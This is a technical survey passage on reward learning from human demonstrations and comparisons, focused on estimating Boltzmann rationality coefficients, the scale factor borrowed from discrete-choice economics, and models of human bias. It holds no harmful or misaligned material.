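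A further obstacle is that calibration measures β per unit of the assigned reward, and a person's own reward has no such units. Ghosal and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every reward function a length of 1, which assumes that people care equally strongly about every task. The problem affects the ratio of the coefficients less. If the designer calibrates demonstrations and comparisons on the same assigned reward, the units cancel. A person who cares twice as much about her own goals may also become twice as sensitive to reward in both roles, in which case the ratio would carry over to those goals even though neither coefficient would. The ratio would not carry over if higher stakes made her more careful only when she had time to think, as the comparers had in the user study.

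### Inferring the reward and the coefficients together

Calibration uses up some of a person's time on feedback that says nothing about what she wants. The alternative is to treat β as another unknown and infer it from the same feedback as the reward. Ghosal and colleagues mention this option but did not test it. With two sources, Bayes' theorem gives

P(θ, β_D, β_C | data) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ, β_D) · P(comparisons | θ, β_C) · P(θ, β_D, β_C).

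The learner can search for the most probable combination of reward function and coefficients, or it can average over the coefficients to get a probability for each reward function.

This can work because noisy people contradict themselves, and a learner can detect contradictions before it knows the reward. The earlier comparer split her five answers to one question three to two, which left a learner with β̂_C = 5 almost certain of the majority answer. If the learner instead starts by treating β_C = 1 and β_C = 5 as equally likely, the split lowers the probability of β_C = 5 to about 0.1 per cent, because someone with that value would almost never split her answers three to two. The learner is then only 73 per cent confident in the majority answer, about the same as if it had used β̂_C = 1.

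When data are scarce, averaging over combinations of reward function and β is safer than searching for the best one. If the learner has seen one demonstration, and some candidate reward function makes that trajectory the best available, the combination with the highest likelihood pairs that reward function with the largest β allowed. The learner then concludes from a single trajectory that the demonstrator is as rational as the model allows. Averaging also gives weight to explanations in which the demonstrator is less rational, until there are enough demonstrations to rule them out.

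*Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations* (Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić, 2020) tested joint inference from demonstrations alone. The paper defines expertise as the ability to choose actions that fit one's own objective, and measures it by the temperature in a soft-Q model of the demonstrator. Simulated people steered a mobile robot to a goal through zones with different rules, such as speed limits, one-way roads and areas to avoid. They differed in how much they cared about each rule and in how well they steered. The learner considered six temperatures, which correspond to rationality coefficients from 0.1 to 100, and 5 to 20 possible sets of preferences.

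Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared joint inference of preferences and expertise with two learners that each fixed one of these at a wrong value, using 300 simulated cases with 20 demonstrations each. The learner with the wrong preferences estimated expertise inaccurately, and extra demonstrations from low-expertise people did not improve its estimates. The learner with the wrong expertise inferred preferences further from the truth. On average, the error measures for joint inference were about two orders of magnitude smaller than those for the other two learners.

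Joint inference did worst with the least expert demonstrators. For such a person, 20 demonstrations were enough to show that the coefficient was low, but not whether it was 0.1 or 0.2. The estimates improved with 40 demonstrations.

The setup of this comparison favours joint inference. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues chose the fixed expertise level from a different group than the true one, so the learner might treat an expert as a novice, while the joint learner's candidates always included the correct combination. When they removed the correct combination, the joint learner's performance fell, and it fell more the further the true values were from the candidates. A designer whose default expertise level is roughly right should expect a smaller gain from joint inference.

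The scale problem reappears in their method. In the 300 cases, the weights of each candidate preference summed to 1, which fixed the scale and made it possible to infer the temperature from the demonstrations. Their other algorithm searches a grid of weights and temperatures by random steps, with only an upper limit on the sum of the weights. Halving every weight and the temperature then gives the same behaviour. With a uniform prior, the original and halved settings are equally probable given the data, unless part of the reward, such as a fixed bonus for reaching the goal, fixes the scale.

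Having several people demonstrate the same task can provide another kind of anchor. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) learns a single policy from a mixed group of demonstrators and an expertise level between 0 and 1 for each person in each state. It doesn't infer a reward, but it assumes that everyone has the same goal, so differences between them reflect skill. Joint inference from demonstrations and comparisons needs a similar assumption, because otherwise the learner could attribute any disagreement between the sources to a difference in what people want.

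### The economists' scale factor

Economists who study travel faced the same problem decades earlier. They had records of real trips (revealed preferences) and answers to questions about hypothetical trips (stated preferences). In *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions*, Ben-Akiva and Morikawa (1990) proposed estimating one model from both kinds of data, explicitly accounting for biases and random errors in the stated answers.

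*Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data* (Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, 1991) lists weaknesses of revealed preferences that also apply to demonstrations. The researcher may not know which options a traveller considered, and attributes such as cost and travel time often rise and fall together, so real choices reveal little about the trade-off between them. A survey can offer known options in which cost and time vary independently, much as a learner can choose which pairs a person compares. However, survey respondents may not do what they say they would.

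In their model, an option's value consists of a part V that both sources share and terms specific to each source. Without the source-specific terms, the probability of a real choice is proportional to exp(V) and that of a stated choice to exp(μV). The scale factor μ is therefore the coefficient of the stated choices divided by that of the real ones, and it is between 0 and 1 if the stated choices are noisier. As in reward learning, data from one source alone are not enough to separate μ from the weights in V.

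The most direct way to estimate μ is to maximise the sum of the two log-likelihoods over all the unknowns at once. Since μ multiplies weights that are themselves unknown, ordinary software for this kind of model could not do so, and Morikawa and colleagues wrote their own program. They also give a procedure that needs only standard tools:

1. Fit the stated choices alone, which gives the products of μ and the shared weights.
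2. Use these products to compute a score for every option in the real choices, and fit the real choices with that score as a single variable. Its coefficient is 1/μ.
3. Multiply the variables in the stated data by μ, pool the two datasets and fit the weights again.

This procedure would apply to reward learning with little change. The designer would fit a reward to the comparisons, use it to score the demonstrator's options, and estimate one number that measures how closely the demonstrations follow those scores.

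Morikawa and colleagues applied the joint method to travellers who could take a train, a bus or a car between two Japanese districts. A rail operator wanted to know how many passengers it would gain by running more high-grade trains. The estimate of μ was 1.33, which suggests that stated choices were slightly less noisy than real ones, but it did not differ significantly from 1.

The sources differed more on the trade-off between time and money. For business trips, the real choices implied that travellers would pay about 1,500 yen to save an hour on the main part of the journey, while the stated choices implied about 400 yen. The joint model gave 560 yen. A likelihood-ratio test can show whether a difference in noise would explain this gap, by comparing the fit of separate models with that of a joint model with shared weights. The separate models had log-likelihoods of −149.25 and −271.18,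 and the joint model had −427.59, so twice the loss of fit is 14.3. The joint model has three fewer parameters, and for three parameters a value above 7.8 is significant at the 5 per cent level. This gives some reason to doubt that the two sources share the same preferences. The evidence is weaker than the test result suggests, because each person answered several hypothetical questions and the test assumes that the answers are independent.

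In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) brought this issue to marketing researchers, who had been comparing fitted weights across datasets without allowing for noise. Weights from a noisier dataset come out smaller even when preferences are identical. Swait and Louviere therefore test whether preferences are equal separately from whether scales are equal. A researcher first fits shared weights with a free scale factor and checks whether separate weights fit significantly better. If they don't, the researcher can then test whether the scale factor differs from 1. If they do, the scale factor has no clear meaning, because multiplying one set of weights by a single number doesn't produce the other.

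*Incorporating end-users' voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* asked people in South Africa and Zimbabwe to choose between versions of an implant. A test found that preferences differed between the two countries, so the researchers could not test for a difference in scale and fitted a separate model to each country's data.

A study of emergency exits illustrates such a failure. *How Simple Hypothetical-Choice Experiments Can Be Utilized* fitted the same model to hypothetical and realistic choices of escape route. Congestion had a weight of −0.41 in the hypothetical choices and −0.14 in the realistic ones, which implies a scale factor of 3. Distance had weights of −0.21 and −0.26, which implies a scale factor of 0.8. A researcher who assumed that preferences were the same in both settings would estimate a single scale factor between these two and might report it as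 a difference in noise.

The test needs at least two shared weights. Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, set the same minimum for estimating a relative scale between two sources. One shared weight is enough to calculate a ratio, as the example of 62 and 88 per cent shows. But any difference between the sources in how much people care about that feature then changes the ratio, and the error cannot be detected from the data. A second shared weight gives a second ratio, so the researcher can check whether the two agree.

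*Public preferences regarding data linkage for research* shows the danger of picking a single anchor. To estimate the relative scale of responses from Scotland and Sweden, the researchers assumed that respondents in both countries had the same preferences about the purpose of the research. They chose this attribute because its weights did not differ significantly between the countries in a model that ignored differences in scale. But each fitted weight is the product of scale and preference, so choosing an anchor because its weights are similar pushes the estimated scale ratio towards 1. The same mistake in reward learning would be to fit both sources with β̂ = 1, find the feature on which they agree best, and use that feature to estimate the coefficient ratio.

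Bradley and Daly also show how much the ratio can affect the learned trade-offs. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of their service. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, first the best of the nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Relative to the first choice, the scale factor fell to 0.73 for the second and 0.24 for the eighth. Having to change buses mattered about as much as a 20 per cent cut in travel time in the model that ignored these differences, and 2.3 times as much in the model that included the scale factors.

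To check whether the method itself produced these scale factors, Bradley and Daly simulated rankings with constant noise, and none of the estimated factors differed significantly from 1. In the real data, separate weights for each position in the ranking fitted significantly better than the scale factors did, so people seem to have changed what they paid attention to as well as how carefully they chose.

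Australian evidence suggests that real choices can be much noisier than hypothetical ones. Hensher and Louviere (1998), in *A Comparison of Elasticities*, combined real and hypothetical commuting choices from six cities and estimated that the coefficient for the real choices was 0.475 times that for the hypothetical ones. Bradley and Daly had expected real choices to be noisier, because a survey excludes many influences that affect real trips but do not appear in the data. For the same reason, comparisons of prepared trajectories may well have a higher coefficient than demonstrations, although neither study involved robots or reward learning.

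Hensher and Louviere's results also depended on how many noise levels the model had. With one noise level for all the hypothetical choices, a 1 per cent rise in fuel cost reduced hypothetical solo driving by 0.80 per cent. When every travel option had its own noise level, the reduction was 0.47 per cent. Davis, Burton and Kragt pass on a related warning that a model which lets both scale and preferences vary between people may still fail to separate the two.

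The economists' source-specific terms deserve wider use in reward learning. They let the model account for influences on only one kind of feedback. For demonstrations, such a term might represent the effort of moving a joystick, which affects what a person shows but should not affect what the robot does. When Morikawa and colleagues made forecasts, they kept the terms that described real choices and dropped most of those specific to stated choices. Reward learning would likewise require deciding which terms belong in the reward.

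If the same person's unexplained influences affect both her real and her stated choices, the joint estimate still converges to the right answer, but the usual formula for its standard error is wrong. Designers often ask one person for both demonstrations and comparisons, so they should be wary of a narrow confidence interval around the coefficient ratio.

### Tuning on held-out data

Many designers would try several settings of the coefficients and keep the one that best predicts held-out feedback. This needs no calibration reward or special software, but the chosen setting can depend on whether the held-out feedback consists of demonstrations or comparisons.

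The kitchen data from the discussion of loss weights illustrate this. The demonstrations follow the model with βθ = 1, and the comparisons of A and C follow it with βθ = 2. The table gives the average log loss on new feedback, where the log loss for a choice is minus the log of the probability the fitted model gave it. Lower values are better. The table uses β̂_D = 1 throughout.

| Setting | Learned θ | Loss on demonstrations | Loss on comparisons |
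|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the comparisons | 1.00 | 1.020 | 0.432 |
| β̂_C = 1, loss weight 1 | 1.48 | 1.036 | 0.382 |
| β̂_C = 1, loss weight 4 | 1.78 | 1.062 | 0.368 |
| β̂_C = 1, ignore the demonstrations | 2.00 | 1.087 | 0.365 |
| β̂_C = 2, loss weight 1 | 1.00 | 1.020 | 0.365 |

If the designer keeps β̂_C at 1 and tunes only the loss weight, the result depends on the choice of test data. Testing on held-out demonstrations favours a weight that ignores the comparisons, and vice versa. Pooling the two test sets would not solve this, because the source with more test items would have more influence on the weight.

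Tuning β̂_C avoids the conflict here because the sources share a reward and differ only in noise. At β̂_C = 2, the model predicts both sources as well as possible, so tuning on either test set gives the same value. If the sources implied different trade-offs, as the Japanese travel data may have done, no coefficient would give the best predictions on both test sets, and the designer would have to decide which source comes closer to what people want. The designer can check for this by tuning on each source in turn. Similar values suggest that a coefficient ratio can reconcile the sources, while a large disagreement points to a problem with the shared reward, the choice sets or the model of the demonstrator.

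If the designer measures success by the share of held-out comparisons predicted correctly, every row of the table scores 88 per cent, because every learned reward ranks A above C. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the predicted reward difference, so it gives no direct information about β̂_C.

When demonstrations and comparisons cover separate features, even the log loss can't identify the ratio of their rationality coefficients, because the reward weights can compensate for any change in it. To test the ratio, the designer would need to collect feedback on choices that trade one source's features against the other's.

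### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All these methods assume a particular link between what people want and what they do. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue that we cannot infer this link from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. We observe only the behaviour, and for any reward function, some planner turns it into exactly that behaviour. Even knowing what a person would do in every situation is therefore not enough to determine her reward function.

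Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not select the sensible one, because some absurd explanations are almost as simple as any explanation can be. Suppose the kitchen demonstrator usually goes round the table. She might be perfectly rational and value nothing except taking the actions she in fact takes. She might be perfectly irrational, with the negative of that reward function, and always do the opposite of what would serve her. Or she might have no preferences and act from habit. Given a full description of her behaviour, each of these explanations takes only a few more words to state. The sensible explanation, that she wants to keep the cup safe and sometimes makes mistakes, is probably more complex because it has to describe her goals and her failings separately. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs assumptions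 about how people's behaviour relates to their values, and that observation cannot provide them.

A Boltzmann model with one coefficient makes such assumptions implicitly. It requires β to be positive, which excludes a person who consistently acts against her own interests. The data cannot exclude her, because reversing the sign of both the reward and β leaves every probability unchanged. The model also treats every departure from the best option as random noise whose probability depends only on the reward lost. If the demonstrator brushes past the chair every time because she misjudges the width of the robot, the learner cannot treat this as a mistake and has to infer that she likes that route. Building the reward from a few features excludes the explanation that she values whatever she happens to do, provided that the features are too coarse to distinguish her exact actions.

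Learning from two sources adds the assumption that the demonstrator and the comparer pursue the same reward. The economists' test can provide evidence against this assumption only in combination with the other assumptions, because a systematic error in one source looks like a difference in preferences.

A designer can calibrate a rationality coefficient by asking a person to pursue a reward function that the designer has written down. The goal is then known, so the designer can measure how far she falls short of it without having to infer it from her behaviour. The measurement relies on her trying to do what she was asked, and using it later relies on her making the same kinds of error when she pursues her own goals.

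## Human errors that a single coefficient cannot describe

A rationality coefficient describes random errors that become rarer as the reward they lose increases, so it cannot describe an error that goes the same way every time. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting two weeks of work, and still misses it. A learner that assumes only random noise can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work because they know people tend to do this, but the Boltzmann model doesn't include that tendency.

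Suppose the demonstrator in the kitchen has β = 5 but wrongly believes that the robot gets stuck on 60 per cent of its trips round the table and then earns nothing. She expects route A to earn 0.4 on average instead of 1, so she shows A 36 per cent of the time, B 59 per cent and C 5 per cent. A designer who calibrated β_D on the true rewards would find that she earns 0.66 on average and estimate β_D at about 1. But someone with β = 1 and no false beliefs would show A 51 per cent of the time and B 31 per cent, and no positive coefficient can make B more common than A.

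### A bias in one source only

If the same person compares two finished trips, one round the table and one past the chair, her false belief does no harm, because she can see that the robot did not get stuck. With β_C = 5, she prefers A 92 per cent of the time. Ghosal and colleagues note more generally that a demonstrator has to plan, which requires beliefs about how the world responds to actions, while someone who judges two completed trajectories does not. They suggest that if a robot could recognise a bias, it could ask for a type of feedback that the bias does not affect. However, if the clips stop halfway, the person comparing them has to predict the rest and can make the same mistake as the demonstrator.

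Lowering β̂_D can limit the damage when the learner also has comparisons, even though it misdescribes the error. Suppose the learner receives equal numbers of demonstrations and comparisons of A and B from this person, and estimates a separate reward for each route. If it assumes a coefficient of 5 for both sources, it estimates that A is better than B by 0.13, while the true gap is 0.5. Lowering β̂_D to 1 raises the estimate to 0.40, because it gives the demonstrations less weight relative to the comparisons. With demonstrations alone, the learner would rank B above A at either value of β̂_D.

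### Simulated biases

Ghosal and colleagues tested whether a fitted coefficient can make up for a bias that the learner doesn't model. They simulated demonstrators with β = 1 whose estimates of future reward were distorted in one of three ways:

- **Myopia** is a discount factor γ that is too low. At γ = 0.5, a reward three steps away counts for an eighth of its value.
- **Extremal bias** gives too much weight to the most intense moment of an experience. The value of a state becomes V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max(r(s, a), (1 − α)·r(s, a) + α·V(s′)), with the sum running over the possible next states s′. At α = 1 the person judges a path by its best single step, and at α = 0 by the immediate reward.
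- **Optimism** distorts the chances of each outcome, so that the person plans with P̃(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s, a) · exp(τ·(r(s, a) + γV(s′))). A negative τ makes her a pessimist.

Suppose a move has a 90 per cent chance of leading to a future worth 1 and otherwise leads to one worth 0. Ignoring discounting, someone with τ = 2 overestimates the chance of success as 98.5 per cent, while someone with τ = −2 underestimates it as 55 per cent. This bias would have no effect if every move had a certain outcome.

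One learner used the default β̂ = 1, which set the correct noise level but did not account for the bias. Another fitted β̂ to calibration data, and a third was given the exact form of the bias. For myopia and extremal bias, fitting β̂ lowered regret compared with the default, but often not to the level of the learner that was given the bias. For optimism, fitting β̂ did not help, and regret rose as τ moved away from zero.

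Ghosal and colleagues also simulated demonstrators with both myopia and extremal bias, with γ and α set to 0.5. Average regret was 0.37 (standard error 0.12) with the default coefficient, 0.11 (0.08) with the fitted coefficient and 0.05 (0.10) with the true model of the bias. These errors are too large to distinguish the fitted coefficient's performance from the true model's. Even the fitted coefficient's gain over the default is only about 1.8 standard errors if the runs were independent. The result is encouraging, but it covers only demonstrations and one pair of settings.

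Myopia can affect comparisons too, unlike a false belief about the robot. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated comparers who discounted the later parts of each trajectory, fitting the coefficient once again lowered regret. But even the learner given the correct model of the bias could recover the reward from comparisons only over a narrower range of γ than from demonstrations. Fitting made little difference for emergency stops.

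### Why a good fit can give the wrong reward

To find out when fitting works, Ghosal and colleagues took a biased demonstrator with a known reward and measured how well the Boltzmann model explained her behaviour under many other reward functions. They measured fit by the KL divergence between her policy and the policy each reward function would produce, where a low value means a good fit.

A good fit is not enough to identify the true reward, because many rewards can fit equally well, as they did for the extremely short-sighted demonstrator in the calibration simulations. The same problem can arise when the fit is poor. At τ = 40 and τ = −40, the Boltzmann model matched the demonstrator about equally badly under every sampled reward function, so her behaviour gave the learner no reason to favour the true one. For extremal bias, the fitted learner did about as well as the one that knew the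 bias at the settings where the divergence between model and demonstrator varied widely across reward functions.

The best-fitting β hardly varied between reward functions at any level of extremal bias, whether or not fitting it helped, so a stable β does not guarantee that fitting it will help.

The kitchen demonstrator who expects the robot to get stuck is a worse case, because the reward that fits her best is wrong. If the learner assumes β̂_D = 5 and gives A, B and C rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the Boltzmann model reproduces her choices exactly. Testing it on more of her demonstrations would reveal no problem, yet the robot would brush past the chair on every trip. Her comparisons would expose the error, because she chooses A over B in 92 per cent of them, whereas this reward function predicts 38 per cent.

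### Modelling the bias itself

A learner that knows the form of a bias can correct for it, but nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah and colleagues therefore tested whether a learner can learn the bias from data. They trained a neural network planner to predict the person's behaviour from a map and a reward function. The learner then searched for the rewards that made the network reproduce what the person did.

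The simulated people moved around 14-by-14 grid worlds. One planned optimally. Two discounted the future inconsistently, so a nearby reward could tempt them off course, but one of them foresaw this and planned around it. Of the other three, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about where its moves would lead, and one was underconfident. Each of the six also had a noisy version, making twelve demonstrators. In one method, the network trained on 7,000 tasks with known rewards before the learner inferred the rewards of 1,000 more. The table shows the reward a robot earned by acting on the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

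| Planner used to infer the reward | Optimal demonstrator | Average of all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on optimal behaviour | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Network trained on Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 73.9 | 79.7 |
| Network trained on the person's own behaviour | 86.9 | 89.5 |
| Exact calculation, with no model of the bias | 98.1 | 71.9 |

Among the networks, learning the person's own way of planning gave the best average. It also averaged well above the exact calculation, which scored 71.9 per cent across all twelve demonstrators. Shah and colleagues nonetheless conclude that approximating a planner with a network lowers the score by far more than learning the bias raises it. They base this on the optimal demonstrator, for whom the exact calculation scored 98.1 per cent and the learned planner 86.9 per cent, but the exact calculation's assumptions were nearly right for that demonstrator.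 Their figures therefore support learning the bias more than their conclusion suggests.

The data requirement is a more serious obstacle, because no one will carry out 7,000 tasks with assigned rewards so that a robot can learn how they plan. Shah and colleagues also tried a method that needs no known rewards. It starts from a network that imitates an optimal planner, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together. Its score averaged about 86 per cent, but fell to about 3 per cent without the optimal starting point. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts this failure, because behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's goals from their way of pursuing them.

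Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, argue that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a reward than rational behaviour, provided that the learner models it correctly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* cites their work as evidence for modelling irrationality explicitly. For example, suppose a person chooses a reward three steps away over a different reward now. If she is patient, her choice reveals only that the later reward is larger. If she halves the value of a reward for every step of delay, and the learner models this, the same choice reveals that the later reward is more than eight times as large. A learner that modelled her as patient would miss this, and would wrongly infer that the immediate reward was larger whenever she took a smaller reward now.

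### Coefficients that vary by state

Letting the coefficient vary is a compromise between a single number and a full model of how a person plans. But each additional coefficient is another unknown, and a different reward can often account for the same behavior as a different coefficient.

Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), so that a person can be more reliable in some situations than in others. The probability of a trajectory becomes

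P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β(s)·r(s)), with the sum running over the states that the trajectory visits.

Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of the same d features, so each person has d coefficient weights instead of one coefficient. Because the formula multiplies the two functions together, swapping them does not change its predictions. Lerner concludes that it is impossible to tell from one person's data which function is the reward. The proposed solution is to observe several people who share a reward but differ in where they are reliable, since the reward is then the factor they have in common.

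This works only if different states share features. If each state had its own feature, the learner could double one state's reward and halve everyone's coefficient there without changing any prediction, no matter how many people it observed.

The formula can also predict a preference between equally good routes, because β(s) multiplies the reward for being in a state rather than the care with which a person chooses there. Suppose two routes each have a total reward of −1, and a person has a coefficient of 2 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The formula predicts that she takes the second route 82 per cent of the time, as if she were avoiding the place where she is most reliable. A rule that gives each single action a probability proportional to exp(β(s)·Q) would not have this problem.

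Lerner did not complete the planned experiments, which would have used data from 88 people playing the cooking game Overcooked. In a preliminary grid-world run with simulated people, the method recovered the weights that had generated the behaviour. This shows that the calculation can work when the model is exactly right, but it is little evidence of how well it would work for real people.

### Coefficients for individual annotators

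Reward learning for language models usually relies on comparisons from many annotators. Giving each annotator a coefficient adds one unknown per person. If the annotators share a reward and judge the same features, the data determine the ratios of their coefficients, just as they determine the ratio of β_D to β_C. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* mentions work by Yamagata and colleagues and by Barnett and colleagues that varies β between annotators.

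If annotators want different things, their comparisons determine only the product of each person's coefficient and her own reward. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, models such differences by fixing β at 1 and writing each annotator's reward as a weighted sum of K shared reward functions. A new annotator then adds K unknowns, and Freedman cites earlier evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to estimate them. Ten comparisons would give only a rough estimate of an annotator's reliability, since the standard error would be about half of β even with a known reward and ideally chosen pairs.

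If the K weights can take any size, they absorb the coefficient, so a careless annotator gets smaller weights. This does no harm when Freedman's method chooses between candidate answers, because each annotator's reward function is used only to rank the answers, and the rankings decide a vote. But the method Freedman builds on requires each person's weights to be positive and sum to one, so carelessness can't shrink them all together and may instead look like different priorities.

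### Coefficients for individual comparisons

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* gives every comparison its own coefficient. A language model acting as a judge estimates the probability D that the annotator's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on the first piece of information. The coefficient is then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(t − D))),

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. On the larger of two datasets, k was 30 and t was 0.4, so raising D from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered β from 0.95 to 0.05.

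The comparisons could not determine these coefficients because each one supplies only a single answer. The best-fitting β would be infinite if that answer agreed with a candidate reward function and zero if it disagreed, so the learner would only be counting disagreements. The judge supplies D, which leaves only k and t to be set using a validation set with known correct answers.

The experiments used questions with a correct answer and a biased one, and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger dataset, a language model answered 42.4 per cent of test questions correctly before training, 1.8 per cent after training with β = 1, and 67.6 per cent after training with the judge's coefficients. Fixed coefficients of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did no better than 1, which is expected if a constant coefficient mainly rescales the reward.

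The varying coefficient works because it depends on the answer as well as the question. Suppose an annotator picks the biased answer three times and the correct one once. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward puts the biased answer ahead by 1.1. If the judge assigns D = 0.5 to the biased answer and 0.3 to the correct one, the correct answer comes out ahead by 2.6. A coefficient that depended only on the question could not put the correct answer ahead, because the biased answer was chosen more often and would stay ahead at any positive value. In an additional test on the smaller dataset, coefficients based on the question alone led to 9.4 per cent correct answers, about the same as β = 1, while coefficients based on the chosen answer led to 54.6 per cent.

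However, a β that depends on the answer no longer describes how a person chooses. With a reward gap of 2 and the coefficients above, the formula gives probabilities of 0.87 for the correct answer and 0.48 for the biased one, which add up to more than 1. The coefficient acts more like a weight on each piece of evidence, set by the judge's score for the answer. A judge that scored the wrong answer higher could overturn a correct majority just as easily.

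The gains depended heavily on how well the judge identified each bias. For biases that it identified more than 85 per cent of the time, training with its coefficients improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points. For the four biases where the judge's accuracy was below 55 per cent, the improvement was at most 1 point. Since the annotators were simulated, the results don't show how often the judge would dismiss a real person's sincere preference as a bias.

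### Coefficients for individual features

A demonstrator may attend carefully to one part of a task and neglect another. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes someone who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the coffee well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to how close it comes to a person. With a low β_D, the robot would give less weight to everything in her demonstrations, including what they show about the laptop.

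Merker and colleagues instead give each feature l its own coefficient in each comparison i. If the trajectory has features φ_l and the reward has weights w_l, the probability of choosing trajectory ξ is

P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ β_{i,l} · w_l · φ_l(ξ)), with the sum running over the features.

Giving each of k features its own coefficient could add k unknowns per comparison. The data could not separate these coefficients from the weights, because only the products β_{i,l}·w_l affect the choice. Merker and colleagues therefore assign the coefficients instead of fitting them, using zero for features they assume the person ignored and a fixed positive value for the others. An earlier method identifies the ignored features from patterns in the demonstrations and uses a language model to filter out features irrelevant to the task.

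The robot uses the same list to decide how much to trust the demonstrations. It keeps what they imply about the features the person attended to, discards what they imply about the neglected features, and learns about those from the comparisons instead. In simulations with a robot arm and ten demonstrations, this improved the reward earned by 13.0 per cent after five comparisons and 11.3 per cent after ten, relative to a standard method that kept all the information. The balance between demonstrations and comparisons can therefore differ from feature to feature, which a single coefficient ratio does not allow.

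Merker and colleagues also had the robot tell people which neglected features to focus on, and set the coefficients of all other features to zero for those comparisons. In a study with 12 people, both this explanation and the selective use of demonstrations significantly improved the learned reward. The robot received the true list of neglected features, so the study did not test the method for finding them. Adding the explanation changed both the instructions and the choice model, so the results don't show how much the zero coefficients contributed.

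In simulations with one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the comparisons accumulated, because answers that ignored the other features gave no information about how to balance them against the neglected one. As the neglected feature's weight grew, the limit on the length of the weight vector forced the other weights down. Some participants also wanted to balance the features themselves, and one was unsure how much priority to give the feature that the robot had named. If such a person considers the other features, zero coefficients misrepresent her answer.

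### People who are still learning

A person's errors can also change as she gains experience. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study someone who is discovering what she likes while a program watches, such as a viewer who tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. In one of their models, she chooses action a at time t with probability proportional to exp(β·R̂_t(a)), where R̂_t is her current estimate of her own reward. The coefficient β stays the same, but her estimate improves, so her average error shrinks towards zero.

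In the simplest setting, where the same options are always available, the program can count how often she takes each action. Dividing the logarithm of that frequency by β gives the action's reward, up to a constant that Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix by assuming the sum of all the rewards is known. They prove that the program's average error also shrinks to zero, even though her early choices were based on poor estimates. The method requires a known β, because the program can still infer only β times the reward from her choices alone.

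Another model assumes only that a person's average loss per step goes to zero. A program can then learn to act well by copying her most recent action, but no method is guaranteed to recover her full reward function. For example, once she always watches thrillers, her choices no longer indicate whether she likes them slightly more than comedies or far more. A Boltzmann-rational person would still choose comedies occasionally, and the program could infer the size of the difference from how often she did.

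A designer could instead let the coefficient rise with practice, using one value for early demonstrations and another for later ones. This adds one unknown, the ratio between the two values. With only two routes, the data can't distinguish a rising coefficient from a change in the person's opinion. If someone takes the better route 62 per cent of the time at first and 88 per cent later, her coefficient may have risen from 0.5 to 2 while the reward gap stayed at 1, or it may have been 2 throughout while the gap she believed in rose from 0.25 to 1. When the reward has several features, treating her early and late demonstrations as separate sources and applying the economists' test for a shared scale could help to distinguish the two explanations.

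## How methods for robots and games set the balance

A method that learns from both demonstrations and comparisons has to weight one against the other, even if nobody chooses a coefficient ratio. Early methods set this balance mainly through the order of training, with demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

### Training in sequence

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained programs to play Atari video games. They first trained a policy to imitate a human expert, then trained a reward model on comparisons and demonstrations and used it to improve the policy. In their experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

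Imitation copies a person's actions without inferring a reward, so an imitation phase has no β_D. The final influence of the demonstrations depends on how far later training moves away from them. In the kitchen example from the discussion of loss weights, fitting demonstrations alone gives θ = 1 and fitting comparisons alone gives θ = 2. Suppose a learner starts at 1 and then trains only on comparisons, adding their average gradient to θ at each step. It reaches 1.52 after five steps and 1.75 after ten, and continues towards 2. The length of this second phase therefore acts as a weight. Five steps give roughly the same result as fitting both sources together with equal loss weights (1.48), but after enough steps the demonstrations have no influence.

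### Demonstrations as a prior

Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, kept this order in a method for robots called DemPref, but replaced imitation with a Bayesian prior. The reward is linear in known features, and the weight vector θ has a length of at most 1. After the demonstrations, the robot's belief about θ is

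P(θ | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β_D θ · Σ φ(ξ_D)), with the sum running over the demonstrations.

Each comparison then updates this belief, so the demonstrations keep their influence however many comparisons follow.

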